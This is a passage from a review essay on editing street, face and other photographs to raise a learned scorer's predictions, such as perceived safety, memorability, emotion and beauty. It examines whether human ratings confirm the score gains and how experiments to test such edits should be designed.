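Studies of real neighbourhoods disagree about whether trees make people feel safer. *Urban Trees and Perceived Neighborhood Safety* (2024) cites one study that found a greater sense of safety where there was more tree cover and another that found no evidence that street trees matter much. Greenery probably has some direct effect on judgements of photographs that varies with the plants and the place. A scorer trained on unedited streets probably combines this effect with the effects of other features that tend to appear alongside greenery.

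### Why a validity check misses the fault

A validity check examines the edited picture, but the faults here are in the scorer, and even a perfect edit doesn't fix them. If the software adds a convincing row of shrubs at the right doorway and changes nothing else, the edit should pass all of Tang and Law's tests.

Suppose two towns have identical photographs. In the first, shrubs make people feel safer. In the second, people respond only to upkeep, but shrubs and upkeep occur together so consistently that the ratings of unedited streets are practically the same in both towns. A scorer trained in either town would give the same scores, and GPT-5.4 would accept and reject the same edits. The towns would differ only in how residents respond to edited photographs, so no check that uses only the pictures and the scores can distinguish them.

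A strict check may remove some accidental but real gains. If the editor cleaned the wall while adding the shrubs, people might prefer the result because of the cleaning, but the check would reject the edit if the extra change were large enough. Rejecting it is right for an experiment on shrubs, but it also means that any real gain from a valid edit must come from the shrubs, the one cue that the scorer may have misjudged.

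A check can rule out, though imperfectly, some other explanations for a score gain, such as a change of viewpoint or a missing building. Tang and Law instruct GPT-5.4 to tolerate small shifts in tone and texture, because an editor that works without a mask often produces them, but those shifts might affect the score.

*GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) describes a way to estimate such side effects. For each of 12 scenes, the experiment included the original, three edits (to nature, traffic and buildings) and a control that went through the editor without any of these changes. GPT-4o scored all 60 images one at a time, without being told which version each was, and the analysis adjusted the effect of each edit for the shift in the control.

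Tang and Law report no such control, but they may have the material for a rough one. Scoring the 45 rejected edits with no visible change at the target would show how far the score moves when the editor processes a picture without making the repair. Some of those pictures may have changed elsewhere, so they would have to be sorted first. Even a perfect control would remove only the editor's side effects, and would not correct the scores if the scorer overrates shrubs.

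### FaceLift and the nearest real street

An older system avoided artificial-looking edits by returning real photographs. Joglekar, Quercia and colleagues (2020) designed *FaceLift* to make street scenes more beautiful and to explain which changes did so. They took about 20,000 Place Pulse scenes with at least three beauty judgements each, labelled the highest-scoring ones beautiful and the lowest-scoring ones ugly, discarded the middle, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

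The classifier was right on 63% of test scenes. Adding views of the same places from other angles and from a short distance away raised this to 73.5%. Joglekar and colleagues do not say whether they kept all views of a place together when they split the images into training and test sets. If they didn't, the 73.5% figure is too high.

To beautify a scene, the software described it as a list of numbers, f, from which a generator, G, could draw a picture. It then adjusted the numbers to maximise

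C(G(f)) − λ‖f‖

where C is the classifier's output for "beautiful" and λ sets a penalty on large values. The search began from the original scene, so the result kept some of its appearance. This is a gradient search for a high score, and its output looked synthetic. The software therefore compared the generated picture with the real photographs in its collection and returned the most similar one as the beautified scene.

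In their main test with people, Joglekar and colleagues beautified 100 scenes from the bottom tenth of the beauty scores and ran the system in reverse on 100 from the top tenth to make them uglier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each original beside its new version and chose the more beautiful one, with at least three votes per pair. They chose the picture that was supposed to be more beautiful in 77.5% of cases.

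This is a good result for a system that retrieves photographs, and it is based on human judgement, which Tang and Law's pilot lacks. But the originals came from the two ends of the scale, so nearly any other street will look better than one from the bottom tenth and worse than one from the top tenth. If the beauty of streets has a spread of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the beauty scores are exact, people would prefer a randomly chosen street to one from the bottom tenth about 80% of the time. The figure would be somewhat lower with scores based on a few votes each. A system that returned random photographs might therefore have done about as well, but Joglekar and colleagues report no such comparison.

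The 77.5% also combines the results for beautified and uglified scenes. People could have preferred the beautified version in 77.5% of cases, or in 60% of cases, with 95% agreement on the uglified scenes. Someone who wants to improve streets needs the figure for beautified scenes alone.

Returning a real photograph also hides the problem of non-causal cues. Suppose the classifier gives higher scores to streets with trees, and the generator adds a blurry green mass to the picture. The most similar real photograph then shows a leafy street, along with the tidy buildings and good paving that leafy streets often have. The raters may prefer it for the buildings. Because retrieval also brings in whatever usually accompanies the cue, the test can succeed even if trees have no effect on anyone's judgement. It shows that the system can find a street that people like better than the original, but not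 that they would like the original street better if trees were planted there.

FaceLift's explanations have the same weakness. In one regression, an extra percentage point of tree pixels was associated with a rise of at most about two percentage points in the probability that a scene was beautiful. Joglekar and colleagues suggest that planners can use such numbers to decide how much to change each element to increase beauty. But the regression compares different scenes, so a planner who relied on it would attribute the whole difference in beauty between leafy and bare streets to the trees.

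They acknowledge that some of the suggested scenes differ too much from the originals to serve as plans. Buildings move, roads get wider, and the season or weather can change.

### Asking people about the same street twice

Researchers can measure the effect of an edit on people without a scorer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Static to Dynamic*, using street photographs from Dongguan, a fast-growing city in southern China. They chose photographs in which pedestrians and vehicles filled more than 5% of the image, then used software to remove them and fill in the background. They kept 720 pairs of original and edited photographs in which the edited version looked coherent.

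Forty people, mostly students and staff in geographic information science, rated scenes from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Each person saw the originals and the edited versions in separate sessions at least three days apart, and nobody told them that the scenes were the same. The average ratings were:

| Quality | With people and vehicles | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrancy | 2.928 | 2.561 | −0.367 |
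| Beauty | 2.592 | 2.738 | +0.146 |
| Safety | 2.788 | 2.888 | +0.100 |
| Boredom | 2.858 | 2.944 | +0.086 |
| Wealth | 2.930 | 2.844 | −0.086 |
| Depression | 2.432 | 2.428 | −0.004 |

Each change is the average real gain from one kind of edit, measured on the same streets before and after. District wealth cannot explain the gain, because both versions show the same district. Selection of lucky errors cannot explain it either, because no score influenced which edits the software made. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that flaws left by the removal software could still have affected the ratings. A control version would help here too.

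The results for single images are much weaker than the averages. Wei and colleagues tested each pair separately and counted a change as significant at p < 0.1, a threshold that about 10% of pairs would pass by chance if the edit had no effect. The share that passed was 31% for vibrancy, 14.4% for safety and 8.6% for depression. But of the 104 pairs with a significant change in safety, 82 went up and 22 went down, whereas chance alone would give roughly equal numbers. Removing traffic and passers-by probably makes some streets look a little safer, though these data can't reliably identify which ones.

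It is also unclear how many people judged each image. Wei and colleagues report eight, but if 40 people each rated 72 of the 720 scenes, each scene would have four ratings on average.

They then trained models to predict, from an image's colours, depth and contents, whether removing people and vehicles would change the ratings significantly. This is much closer to what an edit search needs than an ordinary scorer, because the models learn to predict changes in human judgement. The model they chose was right about vibrancy in 69% of test cases. They applied it to 191,852 images across the city and predicted a change in 32.1% of them. Vehicles fill only 3.5% of an average image in that collection and pedestrians less than 0.1%, which means that many of the streets had far less to remove than those in the experiment. Nobody has judged edits to those streets, so the predictions for them are guesses.

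Wei and colleagues had human judgements of edits but did not compare them with an ordinary scorer's output, and Tang and Law had scores but no human judgements. *Robots in the City* (2026) describes an experiment that collects both by varying the robot and the time of day in street scenes and asking models and people which version looks safer. Because both judge the same pairs, researchers can check whether the models' preferences match the changes in human judgement.

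## Experiments in which people judged images edited for a score

Few image studies measure both how much an edit raises the score and how much it improves the intended property. People often disliked audio and video that engineers had tuned for a quality score, but one early test on still images clearly succeeded.

### Making pictures easier to remember

Memorability is a convenient attribute to test because researchers can measure it without asking for anyone's opinion. They show people a long series of pictures, repeat some of them, and count how often people notice a repeat. A network trained on the results can predict how memorable a new picture will be.

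Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used one such network, MemNet, to edit pictures from BigGAN. This generator makes a picture from a class label, such as "cheeseburger", and a list of random numbers z. The edit adds a second list, θ, to the first:

z + α × θ

The number α sets how much more memorable the picture should become. To find θ, they made pictures from 400,000 random lists and adjusted θ to reduce the average of

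(A(edited) − A(original) − α)²

where A is MemNet's score. A perfect θ would raise every picture's score by exactly α. The same θ has to work for dogs, necklaces and cheeseburgers, so it has little scope to exploit the peculiarities of any one picture.

The test used 1,500 pictures, each in five versions with α from −0.2 to 0.2. On average, the score rose by 0.068 for each 0.1 added to α. The higher-scoring versions tended to show a larger, rounder and more central object, with less clutter and brighter colours.

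Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then played a memory game with these pictures. They watched a series of 215 pictures, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever a picture repeated. Each series contained 60 test pictures, which repeated after 34 to 139 others. No worker saw two versions of the same picture, and workers gave 4,740 responses for each of the five levels of α.

The hit rate (the share of repeats that workers noticed) rose with every step of α. In a fitted model, each 0.1 increase in α added 0.19 to the log-odds of noticing a repeat (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.21), or 0.77 over the whole range. If 60% of people recognised the least memorable version of a picture, about 76% would recognise the most memorable one.

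The rise of 0.77 in the log-odds of a hit is a large real gain, though probably smaller than the gain in MemNet's score. That score is roughly a predicted recognition rate, and it rose by 0.27 over the same range. A rise of 0.77 in log-odds adds at most 19 percentage points to a hit rate, so the real gain was at most about 70% of the score gain. The comparison is approximate because MemNet was trained on data from a different memory game.

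People also remember strange pictures, so the edits could have worked by making the pictures look strange. To test this, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed workers a generated picture beside a real one and asked which was fake. The workers' accuracy was about the same at every level of α.

Another experiment tested whether the edits improved memory only by enlarging the object. The researchers learned a second θ that increased only object size, and chose strengths that enlarged objects about as much as the memorability edits had. Over the whole range of strengths, these edits added 0.18 to the log-odds of noticing a repeat, about a quarter of the original effect. Enlarging the object therefore helps people remember the image, but most of the improvement came from other changes.

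The same method raised predicted beauty by 0.072 and predicted emotional valence (how pleasant a picture makes people feel) by 0.044 for each 0.1 increase in α. Workers played the memory game with the pictures edited for beauty and remembered the higher-scoring ones slightly better, by 0.07 in log-odds per 0.1 of α. But nobody rated the edited pictures for beauty or valence, so the real gains in both are unknown.

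### Larger score gains without a memory test

Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, replaced the fixed θ with a small neural network that computes a different direction for each picture. Their method can also learn several directions at once, with a penalty for directions that are too similar. Even with a single direction it raised the scores faster than the fixed θ:

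| Attribute | Score gain per 0.1 of α, fixed θ | Score gain per 0.1 of α, new method | FID, fixed θ | FID, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability | 0.052 | 0.090 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Emotional valence | 0.028 | 0.102 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| Aesthetics | 0.027 | 0.062 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

A lower FID is better, so the larger score gains came with slightly less realistic pictures. Kocasari and colleagues present the steeper rise in score as better manipulation, but they did not test this claim on people. A method with more freedom to raise the score can also more easily raise it without making the intended change.

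The two methods also raised predicted valence in partly opposite ways. The new method made objects larger and more central, while the fixed θ made them smaller and less central. People might like both changes or neither, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Later work on memorability has the same gap. In *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images*, Jing, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how well people remember different pictures of the same kind of object, using 5,000 pictures in ten classes. They then trained an image editor on the most memorable teapots and used it to repaint forgettable ones, often with vivid textures. The repainted teapots scored higher on the team's own predictor, but the team did not test whether people remembered them better. The predictor did not guide the repainting, so the optimizer's curse doesn't inflate this gain. However, the predictor and the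 editor were trained on pictures from the same collection and may share errors.

Jing and colleagues also found that scores from a predictor trained on older memorability data correlated at only 0.26 with their new scores. Part of the disagreement comes from their different scoring rule, which gives more credit for remembering a picture over a longer interval. But the low correlation also suggests that such predictors are much weaker within a class than across classes. If so, the success of the BigGAN edits is more surprising, because those edits never changed a picture's class.

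*Comprehensive literature survey on deep learning used in image memorability prediction* (Sadana, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator designed to produce memorable landscapes. The generator's developers checked the results with a held-out scorer, which cannot replace a test of people's memory.

### Faces

Peterson and colleagues (2022) edited faces to change first impressions, such as how trustworthy someone looks. They fitted linear models to people's impressions and moved each face in the direction that the models associated with a higher rating. According to Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions*, these edits visibly changed the person's identity. That may not matter in a psychology experiment, but someone who wants a better portrait needs it to show the same person.

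Roygaga and colleagues therefore added a penalty for losing the person's identity. They edited faces for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness, and tested the results with predictive models and human ratings. They report that the edits were consistent with people's perception.

Face scorers also become less accurate when the faces differ less. *Capturing variability in children's faces* compares the predictions of Peterson and colleagues' model with people's ratings of 500 artificial faces of children. The correlation was 0.61 for happiness but 0.32 for age. The correlation for age was probably lower because the model had learned from faces of all ages, and these were all young. Edits of a single face vary even less, so the problem described earlier for edits of a single photograph applies to them too.

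Editing a photograph of a face can change how people judge the person without changing the trait they are judging. For example, an edit that makes people trust a man more does not make him more likely to repay a loan. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) point out in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* that social judgements from faces are mostly invalid or of unknown validity.

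### One emotion scorer and three edit spaces

The most informative study of this kind is *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues, 2025). It compares three ways of editing photographs to make them less emotional, with the aim of helping people spend less time online. The researchers measured the predicted emotion, the emotion people reported, and how long they browsed.

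The scorer learned from 20,460 photographs in ten collections with human ratings. It predicts valence and arousal (how strong the feeling is) on scales from 0 to 1, with average errors of 0.11 and 0.12. The target was a neutral valence of 0.5 and an arousal of 0.

The filter edit adjusts settings such as exposure, saturation, contrast and blur, with a penalty if the picture's CLIP description changes too much. The style edit uses a network that represents content and style separately, and changes only the style code. Both edits search for the best values for each photograph.

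The diffusion edit works backwards from the photograph to noise and then regenerates the image, guided by a caption of the original and the gradient of an emotion scorer. It can change what the picture shows, for instance by adding clothes or altering a facial expression.

In tests without people, the filter and style edits moved the predicted emotion further than the diffusion edit across the range of strengths tried, but the difference was small at the strengths later used with people. At those strengths, the paper's fitted lines give predicted falls in arousal of 0.079 for the filter edit, 0.084 for the style edit and 0.077 for the diffusion edit, or about 0.6 points each on a nine-point scale. FID and a similar measure suggested that all three edits preserved image quality.

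For the rating study, 56 people saw 12 photographs, each in five versions, including a plain greyscale one. They rated valence and arousal, with 5 as the neutral midpoint for valence, and image quality. The average ratings were:

| Version | Valence | Arousal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.43 | 4.39 | 3.43 |
| Greyscale | 4.23 | 3.93 | 3.00 |
| Filter edit | 4.32 | 4.34 | 3.05 |
| Style edit | 4.23 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
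| Diffusion edit | 5.23 | 4.00 | 3.27 |

The filter and style edits lowered arousal by only 0.05 and 0.06 points, and neither change was significant. People did notice the edits, since they rated the edited pictures lower in quality. The effect on quality was −0.64 for the filter edit and −0.72 for the style edit, measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's ratings (Cohen's d).

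The style edit also moved valence away from the target, which was neutral. The originals averaged slightly below neutral, and the edit lowered valence significantly further (d = −0.42, p = 0.009). In their discussion, Gebhardt and colleagues say only that the filter and style edits did not approach the target, which understates the result for the style edit.

The diffusion edit raised valence (d = 1.51) and lowered arousal (d = −0.45). Its quality rating was 0.16 points below that of the originals, not a significant difference (p = 0.298), although a small loss remains possible. Converting the images to greyscale, which requires no scorer, lowered arousal by about as much but reduced quality.

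The valence result is not clear-cut, despite its large effect size. Half the photographs were pleasant and half unpleasant, so an average near 5 does not mean each picture became neutral. The unpleasant ones may have improved while the pleasant ones stayed the same. When the researchers treated the 12 pictures rather than the 56 people as the sample, the diffusion edit's shift in valence was not significant (p = 0.293), though the style edit's drop was (p = 0.04).

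But that test could also miss an edit that works as intended. Such an edit lowers the valence of pleasant pictures and raises that of unpleasant ones, and the two shifts partly cancel. Measuring how far each picture's rating is from 5 before and after the edit would be more informative.

### From calmer pictures to less time online

Gebhardt and colleagues tested only the diffusion edit and greyscale in a second, preregistered experiment with a simulated social media feed. One researcher picked the best of eight diffusion edits for each of 812 photographs, discarded photographs with visible faults in every version, and then kept only those that the edit had visibly changed. This selection left 268 photographs and favoured the diffusion edit.

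Participants browsed for five minutes, starting in a feed of original, greyscale or diffusion-edited posts. After 30 seconds, they could switch once to a second feed of unedited posts. The main measure was how long they stayed in the first feed.

Among the 182 people in the analysis, neither kind of edit significantly changed valence or arousal compared with the originals. Average arousal was slightly higher with the diffusion edits (4.54) than with the originals (4.23). People stayed in the first feed for an average of 109 seconds with originals, 107 with greyscale and 102 with diffusion edits (p = 0.874). Each person rated the whole feed once, after viewing it, and different people saw different versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a small emotional effect.

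An exploratory analysis of the 171 people who switched found that both edited groups left significantly earlier than the group with originals. But this analysis excludes everyone who stayed the full five minutes, which was six people in the diffusion group, four in the greyscale group and one in the original group. Removing these 300-second stays lowers the averages to about 82, 93 and 106 seconds respectively, so much of the apparent effect comes from excluding the people who stayed longest with the edited feeds. Gebhardt and colleagues say the result does not show that the edits caused people to leave.

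The researchers inspected the 268 photographs and found that the diffusion edit had also made unintended changes. It had often made people look older or less conventionally attractive, and had sometimes altered their apparent skin tone. They attribute this to the scorer, whose training ratings came largely from Western populations. If those ratings are correlated with age or skin colour, following the gradient towards the target will change those features too.

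Some of these changes may produce real gains, since viewers may feel calmer when they see an older face. But a user who wants a less exciting feed has not asked for their friends to look older. The inspection was informal and did not count how often each change occurred.

### Filters again, with a small effect

In September 2026, Gebhardt and two new co-authors published a second test of filter edits, *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt, 2026). They kept the emotion scorer unchanged but trained a network to predict the filter settings for a requested change in arousal. This takes about 4 milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor, fast enough for live video, whereas the earlier search took 80 seconds on the same hardware. In their review of related work, they credit the earlier diffusion study with reducing time spent on a feed, although that study's preregistered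 analysis found no such reduction.

They showed 54 people 12 Instagram photographs in five versions. The average ratings were:

| Version | Requested change in arousal | Arousal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 4.55 | 3.97 |
| Weakest edit | −0.11 | 4.36 | 3.79 |
| Medium edit | −0.12 | 4.34 | 3.71 |
| Strongest edit | −0.13 | 4.28 | 3.40 |
| Greyscale | none | 4.19 | 3.64 |

All three edits lowered arousal slightly, with effect sizes between −0.25 and −0.30. The differences were significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.021) but not in a t-test (p = 0.099). Rochi and colleagues prefer the rank-based test because many differences were not normally distributed. The evidence is modest under either test, and greyscale had a larger average effect.

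Going from the weakest to the strongest edit increased the fall in arousal from 0.19 to 0.27 points but tripled the loss of quality, from 0.18 to 0.57. The requested change differed by only 0.02 between these two edits, so the useful range of strengths for this method is narrow.

### What separates success from failure

The methods differ notably in whether the edit could change what the picture shows and whether the software searched for edits to each picture separately.

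| Edit | Can change content | Searches separately for each picture | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability, fixed θ | Yes | No | Better memory |
| Emotion, diffusion | Yes | Yes | Lower arousal, average valence near neutral, no significant quality loss |
| Emotion, filter settings (2025) | No | Yes | No significant change in arousal, lower quality |
| Emotion, style code | No | Yes | No significant change in arousal, lower valence and quality |
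| Emotion, filter settings (2026) | No | No | Slightly lower arousal, lower quality |

The edit space is the most obvious explanation. Both clear successes changed the content of the picture, while edits that changed only its appearance had little or no effect on arousal. This makes sense because emotion depends heavily on things like facial expressions and nudity, which contrast settings can't alter. FaceLift, whose suggested scenes people usually judged as intended, went furthest by replacing the whole street. If this explanation is right, it is a problem for anyone who needs to keep the original picture, because the edits that work best on people are also the most likely to fail a validity check.

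But the diffusion edit differed from the other two in its scorer as well as its edit space. It used a separate scorer, trained on the same ratings, that takes the generator's internal values as input instead of the finished picture. Such a scorer may be harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, since outside graders preferred the results of training on a scorer built from an image generator.

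*Data-driven mathematical model of East-Asian facial attractiveness* describes a cleaner comparison of edit spaces. Participants rated versions of 20 generated faces in which the researchers had changed the shape, the reflectance (the skin's surface colouring), or both. The attribute and the starting faces were the same in all three conditions.

Memorability might also be easier to change than emotion, or MemNet might be a better scorer than the emotion network. Goetschalckx and colleagues had already edited pictures for predicted valence with the method that worked for memorability. They could have tested whether it also works for emotion by asking people to rate those pictures.

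The BigGAN and diffusion edits both used a generator trained on photographs, which could also explain their success by keeping the edited pictures realistic. However, the style edit also used a pretrained generator, and people rated the quality of its pictures as low as that of greyscale pictures. A generator is therefore not enough to make an edit succeed, at least if it can change only the style.

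The effect of search strength is harder to judge. The memorability study tested different strengths on people and found that memory improved up to the highest level tested, so it showed no sign of over-optimisation in that range. Gebhardt and colleagues tested each method at only one strength. They suggest the filter and style edits were too subtle to affect emotion, but stronger edits might have reduced quality further without making anyone calmer.

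A fixed θ, or a network that has learned to predict filter settings, must also work across many pictures, whereas a search run separately for each photograph can exploit the scorer's errors on that photograph. This could explain why the 2026 filter edits did slightly better than the 2025 ones, but the two studies also used different photographs and strengths.

Chance alone could explain why the 2026 study found that filters affected arousal and the 2025 study did not. If people's responses to the 2025 filter edit varied as much as their responses to greyscale, the 95% interval for its effect on arousal runs from about −0.23 to +0.13, which includes the fall of 0.19 for the weakest edit in 2026.

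It is also unclear how much the emotion scorer contributed to the success of the diffusion edit. Regenerating a photograph from noise and a caption can change it even without a scorer. In one of the team's tests without human participants, regenerating photographs from emotionally neutral captions raised predicted valence above that of the originals. The originals in the rating study were slightly unpleasant on average, so a general tendency to make pictures more pleasant would also have brought them closer to neutral. In the feed, where the originals were already pleasant, average valence fell slightly, but not significantly. Showing people the same photographs regenerated with the scorer switched off would separate the scorer's effect from that of regeneration.

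## What human ratings of an edit can and cannot establish

Human ratings can establish that the raters prefer an edited photograph to the original. That preference may not be due to the scorer, because some editing software improves every picture it processes. The edit may also fail to achieve its purpose, and other people may dislike it.

### Testing edits with high and low scores

Suppose researchers want to test a scorer that chooses edits to street photographs. They show raters the original beside one edited version, put the edit on the left or right at random, and tell nobody which is which. They include the search's top picks, random edits from the same edit space, and edits with a low score. Two editing programs might give these results:

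| Edits shown | Average score gain | People preferring the edit, program A | People preferring the edit, program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | −1.2 | 60% | 40% |
| Random | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| Top picks | +1.2 | 60% | 60% |

The scorer's top picks win 60% of comparisons for both program A and program B. But people like all of program A's edits equally well, perhaps because the program always brightens the picture a little. The scorer therefore contributed nothing to program A's result. With program B, people like an edit more if it scores higher.

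The slope is how much the real gain rises for each extra point of score gain. It is zero for program A. For program B, the real gain rises by ln(60/40), or 0.41, for every 1.2 points of score gain, so the slope is 0.34. If a scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss predicted people's choices correctly, the slope would be 1, so only about a third of each extra point is real for program B. Choosing edits by score doesn't bias the slope, as long as the ratings aren't used to choose them.

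A single slope can miss over-optimisation, because the real gain may rise across most edits and fall only at the highest scores. Researchers can check for this by including the highest-scoring edits from weaker and stronger searches, such as the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 edits. None of the image experiments described earlier had all these parts. Goetschalckx and colleagues came closest by testing five strengths of the same edit on people.

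In a test of edits, asking the question with two opposite wordings would also expose raters who just click on the brighter picture, because they would choose the same version under both. Abraham, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Crime and Visually Perceived Safety of the Built Environment*, asked half of their 2,371 participants in Stockholm which of two places felt safer, and the other half which felt more unsafe.

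Quintana and colleagues point out that scores calculated from pairwise choices are comparable only within the set of ratings that produced them. Researchers therefore can't collect ratings of the originals and the edits separately and subtract one set of scores from the other.

Viewing order also matters when people grade pictures one at a time. Rochi and colleagues showed each person all five versions of every photograph, always with the photographs in the same order. A photograph may well be less exciting on the fifth viewing, so a fair comparison requires varying the order of the versions from person to person.

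### Fresh raters, and enough of them

Human ratings also vary by chance, so choosing an edit by its ratings brings back the selection effect. Suppose 50 people judge each of 20 edits, and none of the edits makes a difference. The most popular edit will still win about 63% of its comparisons on average. New raters would choose it only about half the time, so confirming that an edit works requires ratings from people whose answers weren't used to select it.

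The number of choices a test needs depends on how strong the preference is. If a fraction p of people prefer the edit, the number is approximately

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

To have an 80% chance of finding a difference from 50% that is significant at the 5% level, a test needs 194 choices if the true preference is 60%. It needs about 780 if the preference is 55%, roughly what the earlier model predicted for the best of 100 similar edits. Distinguishing a 60% preference for the top picks from a 50% preference for random edits takes about 390 choices for each kind of edit, compared with 194 for testing a 60% preference against a fixed 50%.

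These figures count only people who choose one of the two images. Quintana and colleagues also let people answer "Both are the same to me", which makes sense for edits that may be hard to see. If 13% of people give that answer, as in Place Pulse, a test needs about 224 answers to get 194 choices.

The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, as when 194 people each judge a different scene. If 20 people judge each scene, and answers about the same scene have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of choices grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to 563, which takes 29 scenes. Extra raters can't make up for a lack of scenes, because with the same correlation, a test on 12 scenes is worth at most 120 independent choices, even with thousands of raters. Repeated answers from the same rater reduce the information in a similar way.

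### Looking safe and being safe

Even a well-run survey measures only what people think of photographs. For some purposes, that is close to the intended property. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports that people change their routes, avoid streets or give up journeys partly because of how a place feels. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 31% of Stockholm's residents avoided certain places for fear of becoming victims. The city wanted to halve perceived unsafety by 2025. Feeling safe is the intended property in that case, but a preference between photographs would still need confirmation on the street.

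Reducing robberies is harder than making streets look safer, because streets that look safe don't always have less crime. Most studies of this relationship use a scorer's predictions of how safe streets look, since nobody has asked people about every street.

Abraham and colleagues trained a scorer on their participants' 23,710 comparisons and applied it to about a million images of Stockholm. Across 387 small areas, those with more crime tended to have lower predicted safety, even after adjusting for income and land use. The evidence is modest, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.048 for the different types of crime. The scorer also rated much of the city centre as safe despite high crime, and parts of the north as unsafe despite little recorded theft or vandalism, though residents there may report fewer crimes to the police.

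In *What Makes a Place Safe?*, Ceccato, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the same survey with a broader measure of crime that included burglaries. They found no significant relationship between crime and predicted safety after allowing for income and other factors (p = 0.08 in their better-fitting models). In both studies, richer areas looked safer.

In one Beijing district, how safe a street looked was no guide to whether crime was recorded there. *Safe or Unsafe?* (2025) compares predicted safety with police records for 9,654 street segments. The two disagreed on 53.8% of segments for theft and 52.6% for violent crime. We calculate from the published shares that 53% of the segments with a recorded theft looked safe, compared with 46% of those without one. Busy shopping streets may look safe and also offer more to steal, so this difference doesn't show that a safe appearance attracts thieves.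 A single recorded theft was also enough to count a segment as unsafe.

The size of the areas compared may explain part of the disagreement between the two cities. *Safe or Unsafe?* cites earlier research in which safer-looking places had more street theft and robbery when researchers compared single streets or blocks, but less when they compared larger areas. An edit changes one street, so a pattern found across whole neighbourhoods is a poor guide to its effect.

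Quintana and colleagues deliberately left "safe" undefined, so people may also have had traffic in mind, as with Place Pulse. Ceccato and colleagues think traffic influenced the answers in Stockholm, where some of the lowest-scoring areas are close to major roads. *Emotional perceptions can be a tool for predicting street safety*, by Vasquez Guzman, describes a study of crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars at more than 1,500 sites in Hartford, Connecticut. Streets that looked safe, beautiful or wealthy had fewer such crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road design and neighbourhood demographics. Streets that looked lively had more, perhaps because more people use them. Researchers testing edits should therefore ask raters about a specific danger, such as robbery after dark.

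### How an edit can break the relationship

Even if a street's appearance reliably predicts its crime rate, it may stop doing so after an edit. Suppose well-kept streets have fewer robberies because their residents know each other and watch the street. A visitor who sees fresh paint can then correctly infer that the residents are watchful. If the council repaints a neglected street on the basis of a scorer's output, the street will look safer, but its residents will be no more watchful. This is the same problem as with greenery and upkeep, except that here the raters can be misled as well as the scorer.

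Robberies could even rise. If twice as many people walk there at night because of the paint and the risk per walk stays the same, robberies double. But more passers-by might deter robbers, which would lower the risk per walk. Abraham and colleagues cite research suggesting that extra activity can create opportunities for crime up to a point and deter it beyond that.

Appearance can change drivers' behaviour too. In *How does street space influence crash frequency?*, Stiles, Li and Miller found the greatest increase in crashes on open streets with a lot of visible sky, roadway and signs. They suspect that these streets look like highways, so people drive faster and less carefully. An edit that removes trees and parked cars might make a street feel safer from crime because pedestrians can see further, but it might also encourage speeding.

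*Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025) separately estimates how features such as abandoned buildings affect perceived danger and how they affect crime, which is a useful way to look for such conflicts. If a feature strongly affects perceived danger but hardly affects crime, a search guided by the scorer can easily improve the score by changing it, but the change would do little to prevent crime.

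Few studies measure both outcomes on the same streets. Ryan, Eisenman and Coleman (2018), in *The Role of Street Trees for Pedestrian Safety*, interviewed 181 pedestrians in three Massachusetts cities and mapped crashes between cars and pedestrians. They found a small positive effect of street trees and called for more research. But streets with many trees also differ in other ways from streets with few. Planting trees on randomly chosen streets, then comparing crashes and robberies there with those on similar streets left alone, would give stronger evidence.

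The same gap exists away from streets, as Gebhardt and colleagues found when their diffusion edits did not significantly shorten browsing.

### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

A rating also depends on who gives it. Taylor and colleagues studied which images the LAION aesthetic predictor scores highly, using about 1.2 billion web images that it had scored at 4.5 or more, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern western art. They focused on images that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality in computer vision research.

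Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no Islamic or Egyptian art and nothing from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. This is probably partly because the predictor tends to give low scores to pictures of three-dimensional objects.

On WikiArt, the predictor was far more likely to give high scores to realistic scenes. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, but to one of 762 by Pablo Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. Among the web images, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions are a rough guide to who is pictured, so this may partly reflect the kinds of photographs whose captions mention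 gender.

Taylor and colleagues also found that, in the training data, photographs from the competition website had about 210 votes each, but most of the AI-generated images and logos had only one, so their "average" rating was one person's opinion. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of generated images, and 18 people rated the logos.

A preference for realism isn't necessarily an error. If the photographers who voted do like realistic scenes, making a picture more realistic can improve it for them. For someone who prefers Picasso, the same edit only exploits the scorer. Taylor and colleagues did not ask people to rate the images, so we don't know how often the predictor disagrees with any particular group. They suggest treating its score as a measure of photorealism, so users would at least know what they are optimising.

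### One thousand people in five countries

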